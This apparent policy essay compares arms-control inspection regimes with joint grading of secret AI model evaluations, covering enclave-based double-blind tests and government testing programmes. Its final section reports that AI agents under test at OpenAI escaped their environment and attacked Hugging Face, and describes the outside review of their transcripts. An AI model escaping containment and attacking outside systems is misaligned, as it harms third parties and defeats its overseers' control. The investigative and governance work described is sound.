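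The factory at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that it allowed. The two had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters, but the second stage of the SS-25 was 3.07 metres long and that of the SS-20 was 2.87 metres. The monitors therefore had to detect a 20-centimetre difference in a stage inside a closed canister. They never entered the factory, but they measured every railcar big enough to hold a missile, then the canister inside it, and eight times a year they could choose a canister to be opened.

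Eight openings a year wouldn't catch much cheating. If the factory shipped 80 canisters in a year and five held banned missiles, eight random openings would miss all five about 58 percent of the time. The United States therefore wanted to X-ray every missile car with a machine called CargoScan. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie, the general who ran the American inspections, explained that the machine would also detect an SS-20 hidden in a sleeve that made it look like an SS-25. He thought the Soviets were unlikely to cheat this way at their one site where 30 Americans lived.

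The host country kept tight control over visiting inspectors. Under the treaty's inspection protocol, published online by the Federation of American Scientists, each government sent the other lists of up to 200 proposed inspectors. The host could strike any proposed factory monitor from the list within 20 days, and could later have an inspector removed for breaking the rules. Escorts decided where inspectors went and took photographs at their request, and each side kept a print. One person from each side signed every measurement, and the host could add comments to the final report. But if a covered object was big enough to be a banned missile, the host had to show that it wasn't, for example by weighing it or lifting part of the cover.

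INF inspectors also had to keep what they learned secret, even after they left the job. They needed only their own government's permission to disclose it, so the rule kept them from talking to newspapers but not from reporting to Washington or Moscow. After the first round of inspections, the head of the American inspection agency said that the United States now knew more about Soviet forces. The inspections produced no great espionage scandal, probably because each host assumed from the start that its visitors worked for a rival.

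The worst dispute was over how much of a missile an X-ray machine would show. On 1 March 1990 a railcar carrying a missile left the Votkinsk factory, and the Soviets refused to let the Americans X-ray it. Both sides agreed to hold the car in a building in the American compound, under constant American watch, while their governments talked. On 9 March the Soviets moved it out anyway, and two more missiles left without an X-ray. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990), the Soviets wanted to be sure the machine photographed only as much of a missile as it needed to establish the dimensions. The American secretary of state protested. Experts from both capitals then spent five days at the factory adjusting the procedure, and the machine was running by the end of the month.

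Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could check only the places that the two governments had listed. East Germany turned out to be secretly holding 24 Soviet-made SS-23 missiles, which Moscow claimed to have handed over before the treaty took effect. In the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the agency's deputy director said that inspections couldn't guarantee that the Soviets had no missiles hidden at unlisted sites. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which no inspectors were left to examine.

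### Neighbours who check each other's uranium

Argentina and Brazil built rival nuclear programmes under military governments. After both returned to civilian rule, their presidents toured each other's uranium enrichment plants, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Brazilians inspect Argentine sites and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones. Most inspectors keep their jobs in their own country's nuclear institutions and work for ABACC when it calls on them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, also checks the sites under an agreement with both countries and ABACC.

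The inspectors work rather like auditors. At an enrichment plant, they weigh the cylinders of uranium that go in and come out, analyse samples, read the operator's records, and use seals and cameras to monitor stored material. If 1,000 kilograms go in and 990 come out, they have to account for the other 10 as material in the pipes, material in the waste or measurement error. They can do this without learning how the centrifuges work.

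Brazil took advantage of this at its Resende plant, where it put panels around the centrifuges to protect what it called its own design. In 2004 the panels led to a dispute with the IAEA, which worried that they might hide pipes for diverting uranium or enriching it further than Brazil had declared. Under a settlement late that year, inspectors got a better view of the surrounding pipes and valves while the centrifuges stayed covered.

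Neither Argentina nor Brazil appears to have publicly accused the other's inspectors of stealing secrets, and ABACC has worked for more than thirty years. But it isn't a hard test of joint staffing, because the two countries had largely settled their rivalry before the first inspection and neither had built a bomb.

### Managed access at chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers thousands of ordinary factories because many chemicals used in weapons also have commercial uses. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, employs inspectors from many countries. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" of almost any site, including a military base with no link to chemistry. The negotiators reconciled these inspections with military and commercial secrecy through "managed access", which the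 convention's verification annex sets out in detail.

The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. The host and the inspectors then agree on the boundary of the site, and the inspectors may watch the exits so that nobody drives evidence away. Next, the host and the inspectors negotiate which places the inspectors will enter. Before they go in, the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and switch off displays. If the site has too many sensitive buildings, the inspectors can choose some at random, and in exceptional cases the host may admit only individual inspectors to a particular area.

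A host that covers something must make every reasonable effort to show that what it has hidden has nothing to do with the accusation. It might lift part of a cover or open a door so that the inspectors can look in from the entrance. The INF negotiators had used the same idea for shrouded objects.

The host can also limit chemical analysis to checking for listed chemicals and their breakdown products. A full analysis of a reactor sample could reveal a company's recipe. The inspectors' instrument can instead compare the sample with a library of relevant chemicals and show only the matches.

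Nobody knows how well managed access works against a hostile host, because no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years. The inspectors' experience comes mainly from declared factories and stockpiles. Congress gave the president power to refuse an inspection in the United States on national security grounds, and the Senate made it a condition of joining that no samples leave the country for analysis.

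A separate annex on confidentiality governs the information OPCW inspectors bring back. Member states label what they consider secret, and staff see it only if their work requires it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and a commission can hear disputes over leaks. The OPCW isn't liable for a leak by one of its employees.

The best-known leak concerned the OPCW's investigation of an alleged chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma. In March 2019 an OPCW team reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon there. Two months later an internal engineering paper became public. Its author thought the gas cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from aircraft. An OPCW inquiry found in 2020 that two former officials had breached confidentiality, and the director-general said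 the evidence didn't support their views. Russia kept citing the dissent, even after another OPCW team blamed the Syrian air force in 2023.

This was much closer to grading than anything at Votkinsk, since specialists in a neutral body had to interpret ambiguous evidence while rival governments waited for the answer. A leaked paper revealed their disagreement despite secrecy rules, and the losing side could then quote an expert. A grading panel that publishes one score and hides dissenting opinions would face the same risk.

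The OPCW's headquarters is also a target for espionage. In April 2018 Dutch officials caught four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car parked beside it. A neutral body that stored two rivals' weapons questions and answers would attract more spying.

### A light instead of a measurement

A cover is little use when inspectors have to examine the secret object itself, such as a nuclear warhead due for dismantling. From 2007 Britain and Norway worked on a way to confirm that a closed container held what the host claimed without letting the inspectors learn how the weapon worked. In a 2009 exercise in Norway they swapped roles, with Norway playing a state with nuclear weapons and Britain playing inspectors from a state without them. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium.

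Plutonium gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies. A detector that recorded all of them would show which isotopes a warhead contained and perhaps something about its construction. An information barrier keeps this recording from the inspectors and shows them only an agreed result.

Before the inspection, both sides agree on a question, for example whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below a threshold typical of weapons material. They test the measuring device on samples whose composition they both know to confirm that it gives the right result. The host then puts the closed container in front of the detector. Electronics in a sealed box measure the ratio, compare it with the threshold, delete the data, and then turn on a green or red light. Both sides can test the device again on a known sample before they trust the result.

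Each side still has a reason to distrust the measuring box. The host fears that the inspectors have hidden a memory chip in it, and the inspectors fear that the host has built it to show green no matter what is in the container. It helps if the two sides design the box together. They can also make several identical copies, use one that the inspectors choose at random, and let the inspectors take another apart. The host can't let them take home the copy that measured the warhead, in case it stored data about the warhead.

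A green light also doesn't show where the container has been, and a host could swap the warhead after the measurement, so the exercise used seals and close watch to follow the container from room to room. Britain and Norway are allies and the warhead was a mock-up, so their work mainly shows that the procedure is practical. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on similar devices for material from real weapons, but never put them into regular use.

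### Spying through a neutral commission

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM answered to the Council, but governments lent it many of its inspectors and kept paying them. The United States also supplied a U-2 spy plane. UNSCOM had little choice but to borrow inspectors, because few people outside the intelligence services and weapons laboratories of a handful of states knew what to look for.

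UNSCOM's inspectors saw factories, military bases and large numbers of documents. Iraq hid material, moved records and delayed teams at the gate. In 1996 the two sides agreed that only a few inspectors would enter sites Iraq called sensitive. In early 1998 they agreed that senior diplomats would accompany inspectors through eight presidential compounds. UNSCOM still had successes, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to having made biological weapons.

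UNSCOM began listening in on Iraqi communications to find out how Iraq was hiding things. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used this work, and equipment it had placed with the inspection teams, to spy on the Iraqi military for its own purposes. American officials acknowledged helping UNSCOM but denied using it to undermine the Iraqi government. Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector, was one of the loudest critics. Ten years earlier he had been one of the first American officers at Votkinsk.

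The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British bombing began, and UNSCOM never returned. Iraq had obstructed inspections long before the spying reports, so the reports alone didn't end the inspections. But they confirmed a complaint Iraq had made for years, which made it harder for other governments to defend UNSCOM.

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose staff had to be UN employees and could not take instructions from any government. Its chairman, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them information in return. UNMOVIC inspected Iraq for less than four months before the 2003 invasion, too short a time to show whether the stricter rules would have held.

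### Iran's refusals

Governments can also weaken an inspection by rejecting inspectors. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, the agency proposes inspectors by name, and the state has 30 days to accept or object. The state can withdraw its acceptance later. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the agency's director general can take the matter to its 35-country board.

In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said they made up about a third of the core group of experienced inspectors assigned to Iran and had rare knowledge of enrichment. He granted that the agreement formally permitted the withdrawals but condemned them as a serious blow to the agency's work. The IAEA still had inspectors who could count cylinders and change seals, but it lost some of the people most likely to notice undeclared changes to a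 plant. Late in 2024 Iran agreed to consider accepting four experienced inspectors.

War then stopped most inspections. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and a new war broke out in February 2026. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported on 19 November that Iran had given inspectors no access to the bombed facilities since the first strikes. In the previous quarter, they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent before the 2025 strikes. In a report on 13 November, the agency couldn't rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency's board had referred Iran to the Security Council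 in September.

In *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, Iran's ambassador said that holding his country responsible for the interruption of inspections meant blaming the victim. A deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors could return to the damaged sites only after a permanent end to the war and once Iran's conditions had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. The refusals of 2023 made inspections worse, but the bombing and Iran's response to it left the agency unable to inspect the sites it most wanted to see.

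### What is left in 2026

Much of the system that the United States and Russia built for inspecting each other no longer operates. New START, a 2010 treaty that limited their long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. In some of them, inspectors chose a missile and the host opened its front end with the warheads covered, so that the inspectors could count the shapes without seeing the weapons. The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

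In September 2025 Russia offered to respect New START's limits for another year, but "without verification" (FAS, *The Aftermath*). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). No negotiations were under way that month, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026), but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking. Cuts at the State Department and other American agencies have reduced their capacity to carry out a new agreement, according to FAS.

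| Arrangement | Who inspects | What they have to establish | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Each rival's own officers and contractors | That no banned missile remains or leaves the factory | Ended in 2019 |
| New START | Each rival's own inspectors | How many launchers and warheads the other has deployed | Expired in February; no visits since March 2020 |
| ABACC | Each neighbour's experts, under a joint agency | That no nuclear material is missing | Working |
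| OPCW | Its own international staff | That declared activities are lawful and stocks are destroyed | Working |
| UK–Norway exercises | Specialists from both countries | That a closed container holds what the host claims | Research only |
| UNSCOM | Experts, many on loan from governments | That Iraq has given up its banned weapons | Replaced in 1999 |
| IAEA in Iran | Its own international staff | That no nuclear material has gone to weapons | No access to the bombed sites |

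The United States and China have no comparable treaty with each other. China accepts neutral inspectors from the OPCW and the IAEA, but it has never let the United States inspect its nuclear arsenal as Russia did. The United States would therefore enter a joint grading panel with decades of practice at mutual inspection, and China with almost none.

### Counting a missile and judging an answer

The inspectors at Votkinsk left it to others to decide whether the Soviet Union was keeping its word. Lajoie described his job as doing inspections, recording the findings and sending the data to Washington, where others made the broader judgement about compliance. This made joint reports possible, because an American and a Soviet officer could both sign a statement of a canister's length, whatever either government thought it meant. A grader's finding is itself a judgement, so two graders might not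 always be able to sign a joint statement that an answer deserved to pass. They could still jointly sign that the answer came from the agreed model, that both of them had read all of it, and that one had passed it and the other hadn't.

Graders also have to read the part that an inspector can leave covered. Inspectors can measure the length of an SS-25 under a shroud or weigh a uranium cylinder without seeing inside, but graders can't reliably mark an answer with its key step blacked out. Managed access works well when inspectors need to know something that isn't itself secret, as at Resende, where they needed to know the amount of uranium but not the shape of the centrifuge. On the hardest weapons questions, the few sentences an evaluator wants to read may be the same ones the owner wants to hide.

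An information barrier deals with that overlap for plutonium because physicists could write the rule for identifying weapons material in advance. A secure enclave uses the same idea for text, but like the barrier, it can only apply a rule that someone has written.

Each further inspection of the same kind of object also reveals less. Once the Americans had looked into one SS-25 canister, they learned little from the next except that the Soviets weren't cheating. A model's answers to fifty different questions each disclose something different, so spot checks would protect an AI company much less than they protected the Soviets.

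Both sides would also have secrets to protect in a grading room. Soviet inspectors in Utah brought tape measures and a fixed rod, and they left with their notes. Graders from the evaluator's country would bring a classified rubric into a building that the other government might control, so the rule that a host guards its own building would need some adjustment. Under the INF protocol, the two sides kept stored equipment in tamper-proof containers that neither could open alone. A rubric and the decrypted answers could be stored the same way.

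Several other rules could carry over almost unchanged. Lists of approved graders, agreed months in advance, would avoid an argument over every visa. The host could inspect all equipment before it enters, supply the paper and keep the only camera. Each pair of graders could sign a record of what they read and when, and the model's owner could add comments. These rules would keep out unapproved equipment and stop either side from changing its account later, but the graders would still remember what they had read.

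Vetoes would do more harm on a grading panel than they did under the INF Treaty. Each side could draw on a list of 200 names for teams of ten, and the factory monitors' work was teachable, so the Soviets gained little by rejecting an American engineer. Suppose the evaluator nominates 30 cleared experts, of whom only four know enough about failed production steps to grade a question on them. If the model's owner may reject five people without giving reasons, it can remove all four and leave a panel that looks complete but can't grade that question. Iran's refusals of inspectors had a similar effect because they removed the enrichment specialists.

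The START I treaty of 1991 was stricter, allowing a government to object to a proposed inspector only on limited grounds, according to the text published by FAS. Under the rule chemical weapons negotiators adopted for observers, a country that demands a challenge inspection may ask to send one, and the host can refuse, but the final report records the refusal. The same rule could apply to graders, and the test could go ahead only with a minimum number of specialists in each subject.

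The CargoScan dispute shows why a dispute body needs a rule for what happens while it is deliberating. The INF Treaty had a special commission for disagreements, and the governments had signed a detailed agreement on the machine only a few months earlier, but the railcar waited eight days and then left. An AI company with a model ready to release will be at least as eager to proceed as the managers of a missile factory, and its government may have promised it a release date. Rival governments could agree beforehand to hold back a disputed model for a fixed number of days, after which the evaluator's provisional score would stand. Without such a rule, whichever side gains from delay will prolong the dispute.

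Disputes on a grading panel would also be more frequent. Experts on CargoScan could adjust the machine until it showed only the length. If two chemists disagree about whether an amateur could follow a paragraph, there may be no similar adjustment to make, and a commission of diplomats is unlikely to know better than they do. The commission could decide whether the graders followed the procedure, but it would need its own cleared scientists to decide a disputed grade.

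### Joint or neutral staff

The joint arrangements have caused fewer espionage scandals than UNSCOM did, although they sent a rival's own officers into the country. This is partly because the inspectors' loyalties were open. Soviet escorts at Votkinsk knew that the Americans would report to Washington, so they treated each one as a possible spy and limited what he or she could see. Iraq was told that the inspectors served the United Nations, so the discovery that some also helped a hostile government discredited the whole operation.

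Reciprocity probably mattered as well. How the Soviets treated American inspectors at Votkinsk affected how Americans treated Soviet inspectors in Utah, and officials on both sides constantly compared the two. Iraq had no inspectors in Washington and Iran has none, so neither could retaliate in kind against an abuse, and obstruction was their main way to resist. Two states that test each other's models would both be hosts and visitors. This gives a joint panel a protection that a neutral one lacks, provided each state has a model that the other wants to examine.

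That same bargain makes joint inspection fragile, because it lasts only while both governments want it. The pandemic interrupted New START's visits, and Russia later refused to let them resume. Neutral bodies have lasted better as institutions. The IAEA, for example, still has inspectors in many countries during its dispute with one. But a neutral inspector can't do much when a state refuses entry, as Grossi has found.

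Neutral staffing has worked best where the skill can be taught and inspectors need little sensitive information. OPCW inspectors can learn to recognise a listed chemical without knowing how to design a weapon, and the states they inspect can shield unrelated sensitive items from view. Neutral graders of AI models would need the knowledge that other inspectorates try not to spread. UNSCOM needed weapons experts and borrowed them from governments, to which they stayed loyal. UNMOVIC required its staff to be UN employees. The same rule would help with graders' pay and instructions, but an expert who spent twenty years in an American or Russian laboratory would not lose those ties by changing employer.

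Some treaties also provide for mixed inspection teams. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe let a team include people from other member states, so a country short of specialists could borrow an ally's (*Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection*, 1992, in British law). The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* requires a state to issue visas within 48 hours to inspectors it has already accepted and bars nationals of the accusing and accused states from the team, but the treaty has never entered into force.

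In 1993 the United States and China improvised an inspection that was part joint and part neutral. American intelligence claimed that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Saudi officials searched the ship in a Saudi port, with Chinese participation and advice from American experts, and found none of the suspected chemicals. Both governments accepted the result, though China demanded an apology and didn't get one. The inspectors had a simple question to answer, whether certain containers held certain substances, and the Saudis could help answer it without learning anyone's secrets.

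The record supports using joint graders and neutral witnesses on a panel that has to read weapons answers. The graders would come from the two rivals, since both governments already have the expertise and would assume that the other side's people report home. Without reading any answers, staff from a third country or an international body could guard the double lock, check that the enclave ran the agreed model, keep the signed records and note any refusal of a grader. ABACC and the IAEA already divide their work in a roughly similar way, with neighbours checking each other through ABACC while the IAEA checks independently.

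A witness who never reads the answers can't settle a disagreement between two chemists over how to grade them. The inspection record offers little guidance on how to settle one, because few inspectorates have needed anyone to cast a deciding mark. If the governments do call in a neutral expert for disputed answers, there is reason to publish the two sides' own marks as well, since a dissent they try to keep secret may come out anyway, as it did after the OPCW's Douma investigation.

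## Case reports from secret model testing today

A few governments and institutes already have people judge secret model outputs. In nearly every case, the tester and the model's owner are from the same country or on good terms, so they omit protections that rivals would insist on. The cases still show who reads the answers and how much the owner learns afterwards.

### Government testers and their experts

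CAISI, the American testing centre, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 5 May 2026, NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test models before release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Within one country, then, developers will hand over the kind of model that a weapons test needs.

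CAISI can also draw on specialists from other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The government set it up in November 2024 with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST, evaluators from across government may take part in the tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. The taskforce is probably the closest thing the United States has to a standing pool of cleared graders, but NIST didn't say whether taskforce members grade answers, write questions or only comment on results.

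It is also unclear how much of the work is secret. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models would undergo testing in classified environments, but NIST said only that the agreements "support" such testing. Nobody has published how many of the 40 evaluations involved classified questions.

CAISI's agreements help American developers improve their products, but a foreign company would see them very differently. NIST said the agreements also help the government understand the state of international AI competition, which a Chinese company would reasonably take to mean intelligence gathering. The company would object most to the specialists from the Defense and Energy departments, who are also the people most likely to be able to grade a hard answer about weapons.

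CAISI has tested DeepSeek, a Chinese model, without its developer's help and found it weaker in accuracy, security and cost efficiency, according to Nextgov/FCW. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so an American agency can run them on its own computers, which keeps the questions secret without an enclave. But DeepSeek had no part in the grading, and the Chinese government has no particular reason to believe a verdict that an American agency reached alone. China can't test the leading American models this way because their owners don't release the weights.

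### The classified benchmark

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on AI innovation and security, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave a group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities. The group also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The law firm Ropes & Gray points out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the NSA's director, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision about each model after consulting other officials.

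Companies that choose to take part can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. The order calls for protections against leaks, theft and untrustworthy insiders, and rules out a compulsory licence for releasing a model. In August the White House said it had finished the framework on time and was discussing next steps with industry, but it hadn't published the framework or said when testing would begin.

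The companies may learn little about their own results. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, notes that the agencies have to share results with developers only "as appropriate", with no deadline for responding. A developer would also struggle to contest a decision that rests on a secret record and no published standard. In the earlier test with 100 points and a danger line of 60, a company that hears only that its model crossed the line can't know whether it scored 61 or 95, or whether the graders awarded the 15 arguable points, so it can't appeal any particular mark.

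Five Democratic senators raised some of these problems in a 3 August letter. They asked which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a secret annex if necessary. Campus Technology adds that customers won't know which tests the government ran or what counted as a pass.

American companies have reasons to tolerate secret testing. The government buys their products, funds research and controls exports, so refusing a voluntary test could be expensive. Neither Washington nor Beijing has that leverage over the other's companies, and each would want to see the marks before accepting a verdict. The NSA would be an especially bad grader for a Chinese model because a cyber test shows which attacks a model can and can't carry out, and the NSA would be among the first to use that knowledge.

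The framework also reportedly leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Many of the best Chinese models are open and most of the best American ones aren't, so a treaty with the same exclusion would apply mainly to American companies. The 30-day window might be better suited to a treaty, because it would set the kind of time limit that the CargoScan dispute lacked.

### Nuclear specialists and Claude

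The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after American nuclear weapons, began working with Anthropic in 2024. Its specialists questioned Anthropic's Claude models about nuclear and radiological weapons in a top-secret environment. Anthropic left it to these specialists, who had the necessary classified knowledge, to judge whether a reply was correct and dangerous.

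Anthropic learned much less. It said in 2025 that the NNSA shared only high-level metrics and guidance, to protect sensitive nuclear information, and that Anthropic didn't publish the results. The company therefore had to make decisions about its own model based on grades it couldn't check, and the law on Restricted Data may have barred most of its staff from reading the graded answers.

The NNSA drew up a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones, and kept it at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's staff use it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations. In August 2025 the company reported that, in preliminary tests on artificial conversations, the classifier had caught about 95 percent of the worrying ones without raising a false alarm. Real conversations are messier, so these results are weak evidence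 of how well it would work in ordinary use. But the list is an example of a rubric that experts could make less secret while keeping it useful, because recognising that someone wants a bomb takes less sensitive knowledge than judging whether the bomb would work.

Anthropic could trust the NNSA's grades because both wanted a model that doesn't help people build nuclear weapons, and the agency had no obvious reason to exaggerate. A high-level metric from the NNSA would not persuade a Chinese model owner, because the agency's scientists work on the weapons aimed at China.

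Governments might be able to share the list of warning signs more widely than the marks. The United States and China both want to keep other countries and terrorists from getting nuclear weapons, and they could exchange such lists without either side reading the other's model outputs. Each would have to leave out signs that reveal how its intelligence services spot a secret programme. The exchange would improve the filters on both countries' models, but neither government would learn from it how dangerous the other's model is with the filter off.

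### The double-blind test of Gemini

In the summer of 2026 Google let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, with questions that the company never saw. The main tester was AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which opened in January under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by the organisations involved, describes the test as the first use of secure enclaves to protect one organisation's private frontier-class model and another's closed benchmark at the same time.

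The questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. They belonged to a reserve that no model had ever processed, and they covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The procedure that Trask and colleagues set out has seven steps:

1. The owner collects the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator collects its questions and its testing code.
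2. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud service and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, and no other privilege.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of the software inside it and checks that nothing unexpected is running.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its real code and its secret material.
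6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side they agreed on, or to both.

The sixth step is awkward because both sides may have secrets in their code as well as in their data. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code. A program then confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, none of which can send anything out of the enclave. The evaluator can't read the hidden parts, but it can be fairly confident that they won't leak its questions.

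In the general design, the enclave marks the answers and sends the evaluator summary figures. But in the live test, after the enclave had finished, AVERI's staff decrypted Gemini's answers and graded them. Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, an announcement by OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with some qualitative findings and small-scale figures, and nobody published a safety score, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*.

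The enclave hid AVERI's questions from Google and Google's weights from AVERI, but AVERI still read the model's answers, and Google couldn't check the grades. This is the first of the four staffing arrangements, in which the evaluator's own people do the grading, and the enclave left its drawbacks for the owner unchanged. Google could easily accept them here because its customers had been using the model for about a year, so AVERI read little that it couldn't have got by paying for an account. The grading was also simpler than in a weapons test, since AVERI only had to recognise answers that broke the benchmark's safety criteria.

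For a rival's uncensored model, both drawbacks would be serious. Suppose the evaluator's staff read 200 answers and call 12 of them dangerous. The owner believes the right number is 6, but it can't argue because it can't see the answers. The enclave could help if the owner also loaded its own judge model. The judge would mark the same 200 answers against the evaluator's criteria, and the enclave would release only the number of disagreements. If the judge agreed on 8 of the 12 and flagged 3 others, a neutral expert would need to read only the seven disputed answers. An owner could cheat by choosing a judge that calls everything harmless, but the neutral expert would then have only the 12 flagged answers to read.

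The owner could also check the grades years later, once the evaluator had retired the questions. MLCommons plans to replace prompts over time, so it built AILuminate with reserve sets. Weapons scientists can't count on being able to release old questions, because a question that reveals what they know may stay sensitive for decades.

Trask and colleagues describe three gaps in the pilot. AVERI accepted the arrangement even though it couldn't inspect all of Google's code, because running Gemini entirely on open-source software would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders can't build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because the process uses private signing keys. Google's own services also sign and verify the report used to confirm that the enclave is genuine.

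Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave's privacy depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not working together against the user. In this test Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner. AVERI could reasonably assume that Google wouldn't conspire with Intel and Nvidia to steal its safety questions, but a Chinese weapons laboratory would be trusting three American companies that are subject to American law and open to pressure from American intelligence agencies. It would also have to trust the lowest layers of the chips' software, which are closed to everyone but the manufacturer. Trask and colleagues are reassured that these layers are the same for every customer, so a cloud operator can't alter them to attack one of them, but a state that knew of an existing flaw could exploit it without altering the software.

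Human decisions slow these tests more than computing does. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 forerunner in which Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tested the old public model GPT-2 on five rows of a public biology data set. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, but moving the files and computing the result took only 71 seconds of that. Everyone was on the same call and nothing was really secret. By 2026, with real secrets involved, Trask and colleagues considered legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck. If the parties were rivals, each government's security services would want to check every line of code, and every redaction would be a reason to stop the test.

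The pilot included one cross-border test. The Singapore AI Safety Institute separately tested the same model with its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore, without showing them to the American company that made the model. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google's researchers say the method will matter most for sensitive tests, such as those by government bodies or on cybersecurity. Singapore is a friendly state, and its questions weren't about weapons secrets. Its test suggests that two parties in different countries can manage the procedure if they already trust each other a good deal.

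### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked outsiders to investigate. The reviewers were two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. OpenAI's 37-page report and the reviewers' 91-page report both appeared on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The reviewers did much of what a visiting grader would do, although they didn't mark test answers. They went to OpenAI's offices, read secret records of what its models had done, and reached their own judgement.

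METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation. On 29 July METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how good OpenAI's own investigation was. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

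The reviewers planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits. On the first visit they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and eventually gave them a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an improvised message board, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

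To test whether the transcripts were complete, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 percent of that activity, since many had pieces missing. The check is convincing because the board and the transcripts were separate records. But both came from OpenAI, so a host that wanted to deceive could have trimmed them to match.

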